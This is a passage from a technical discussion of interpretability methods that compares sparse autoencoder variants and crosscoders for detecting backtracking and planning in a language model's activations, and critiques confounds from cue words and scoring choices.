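Both per-token dictionaries did worse than a detector that never responds, and the Joint-Chunk versions did only moderately better. The Temporal SAE's score implies that its features were active on at least 48% of the cue-only passages, although the cutoffs let them be active on no more than 5% of ordinary documents. The Temporal SAE also had the best detection rate on the original passages. Its chosen features seem to have relied heavily on the cues, which fits what Ma and colleagues found with other models.

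### The dictionary or the way it was used

A per-token dictionary could fail this test even if its codes contain information about the reasoning step. Wang and colleagues chose the features using the original passages, some of which contained cue words. They could therefore have chosen a feature for the word "wait" over one that responds to backtracking itself but more weakly, and the test would then measure only the "wait" feature. Choosing features on passages without cue words, or training a probe on many features at once, would be fairer to the per-token dictionaries.

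Wang and colleagues also designed the new passages to be harder for the per-token dictionaries. The cue-free versions left out words that had activated those dictionaries' features, and the cue-only versions kept such words. They did not do a similar search for words that activate Mean-Chunk's features. They describe the comparison as a stress test built around the baselines, and argue that it reflects a real need because someone searching for reasoning will often want passages without obvious cues.

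Taking the highest value in each passage may also matter. A 384-token passage gives a per-token feature 384 chances to exceed its cutoff by accident, while a dictionary that encodes 128-token chunks has only three. If these chances were independent, limiting accidental detections to 5% of passages would allow a rate of about 0.013% per token, compared with 1.7% per chunk, so a per-token feature needs a much stricter cutoff. The real difference is smaller because neighbouring tokens resemble each other, but the stricter cutoff would still make a weak signal that lasts through the passage harder to detect.

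Wang and colleagues checked part of this by averaging the finished per-token codes within 128-token chunks and choosing new cutoffs. The standard SAE's detection rate for the original backtracking passages fell by 31 percentage points, and its rejection rate for cue-only passages rose by 24. The Temporal SAE's results changed by at most five points. So the method of combining tokens strongly affects the standard SAE, but it doesn't explain the Temporal SAE's failure.

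The check kept the same features, so another feature might have done better under the new scoring. It also averaged the codes only after the dictionary had left out weak signals, so the signal might have been too weak to enter any token's code. Projecting the passages' average activations onto each feature's direction would help to tell these two explanations apart. If the projections onto some feature's direction distinguished cue-free backtracking from other text but that feature's codes did not, the sparse encoder would be discarding the signal.

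Temporal crosscoders encode a window of activations together, so they don't need to combine per-token codes afterward. *Crosscoding Through Time* reports that they detect backtracking at a 40% higher rate than conventional SAEs and are 15% more effective at inducing it. Both gains seem to be relative, so a 40% increase could mean a detection rate that rises from 10% to 14% or from 50% to 70%. The paper's abstract doesn't give the underlying rates, so it's unclear how large either gain is in practice.

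The 40% figure also can't be compared with Mean-Chunk's 66%, which is a share of passages and more than 13 times the baselines' rate. Mean-Chunk's result comes from passages chosen so that relying on cue words fails. Unless the test controls for wording, a crosscoder's gain could come from recognising longer phrases, such as "wait, that can't be right". The gain in inducing backtracking is useful additional evidence because it concerns what the model does, but a crosscoder feature, too, could work by making the model write cue words.

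### A type of step and a particular plan

Wang and colleagues test for backtracking with passages about people who change course. Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the model whose activations they used, did not write the passages and was not changing its own approach to anything. A backtracking feature in this sense activates on a kind of event described in text. Their planning category similarly covers text that organises actions towards a goal, so a model that makes no plans could still have a feature that activates on every such passage.

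Even in a model's own reasoning, backtracking is a category of behaviour, so a feature that detects it doesn't identify the content of a plan. Suppose a model gives up on solving an equation by factoring and turns to either the quadratic formula or a graph. A perfect backtracking feature would be equally active in both cases, because it represents the change of approach and not the approach that comes next. Someone monitoring the model for a hidden goal would need to know the content of its plan.

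A dictionary could also fail every test of step types and still show some plans, because a plan can reuse the ordinary features of the thing planned. In Haiku's couplet, per-token features revealed that the model was going to write "rabbit", without any feature for planning or for rhyming couplets as a type of text. The negative results of Ma and colleagues are therefore not evidence against the plans that researchers have found with per-token dictionaries, and Mean-Chunk's success doesn't show that it would find such plans.

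Detecting a step type also differs from detecting a plan in timing. A detector of step types can use the whole step, including the sentence that states the new approach, but a plan has to be present before that sentence. A test for plans that uses a span dictionary would therefore need spans that end where the failed attempt ends.

A test for plan content could keep the type of step constant. Researchers could collect cases where a model abandons factoring on similar equations, and split them into two groups by what it tries next. They would look for features that differ between the groups at the end of the failed attempt, before the model has named the new approach. These features may only reflect which approach the equations favour, so researchers would then change them and check whether the model switches to the other approach and adapts the text leading up to it. The test should include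 the codes at individual full stops and line breaks, because an average over the step could show the backtracking clearly but lose a choice stored at one token.
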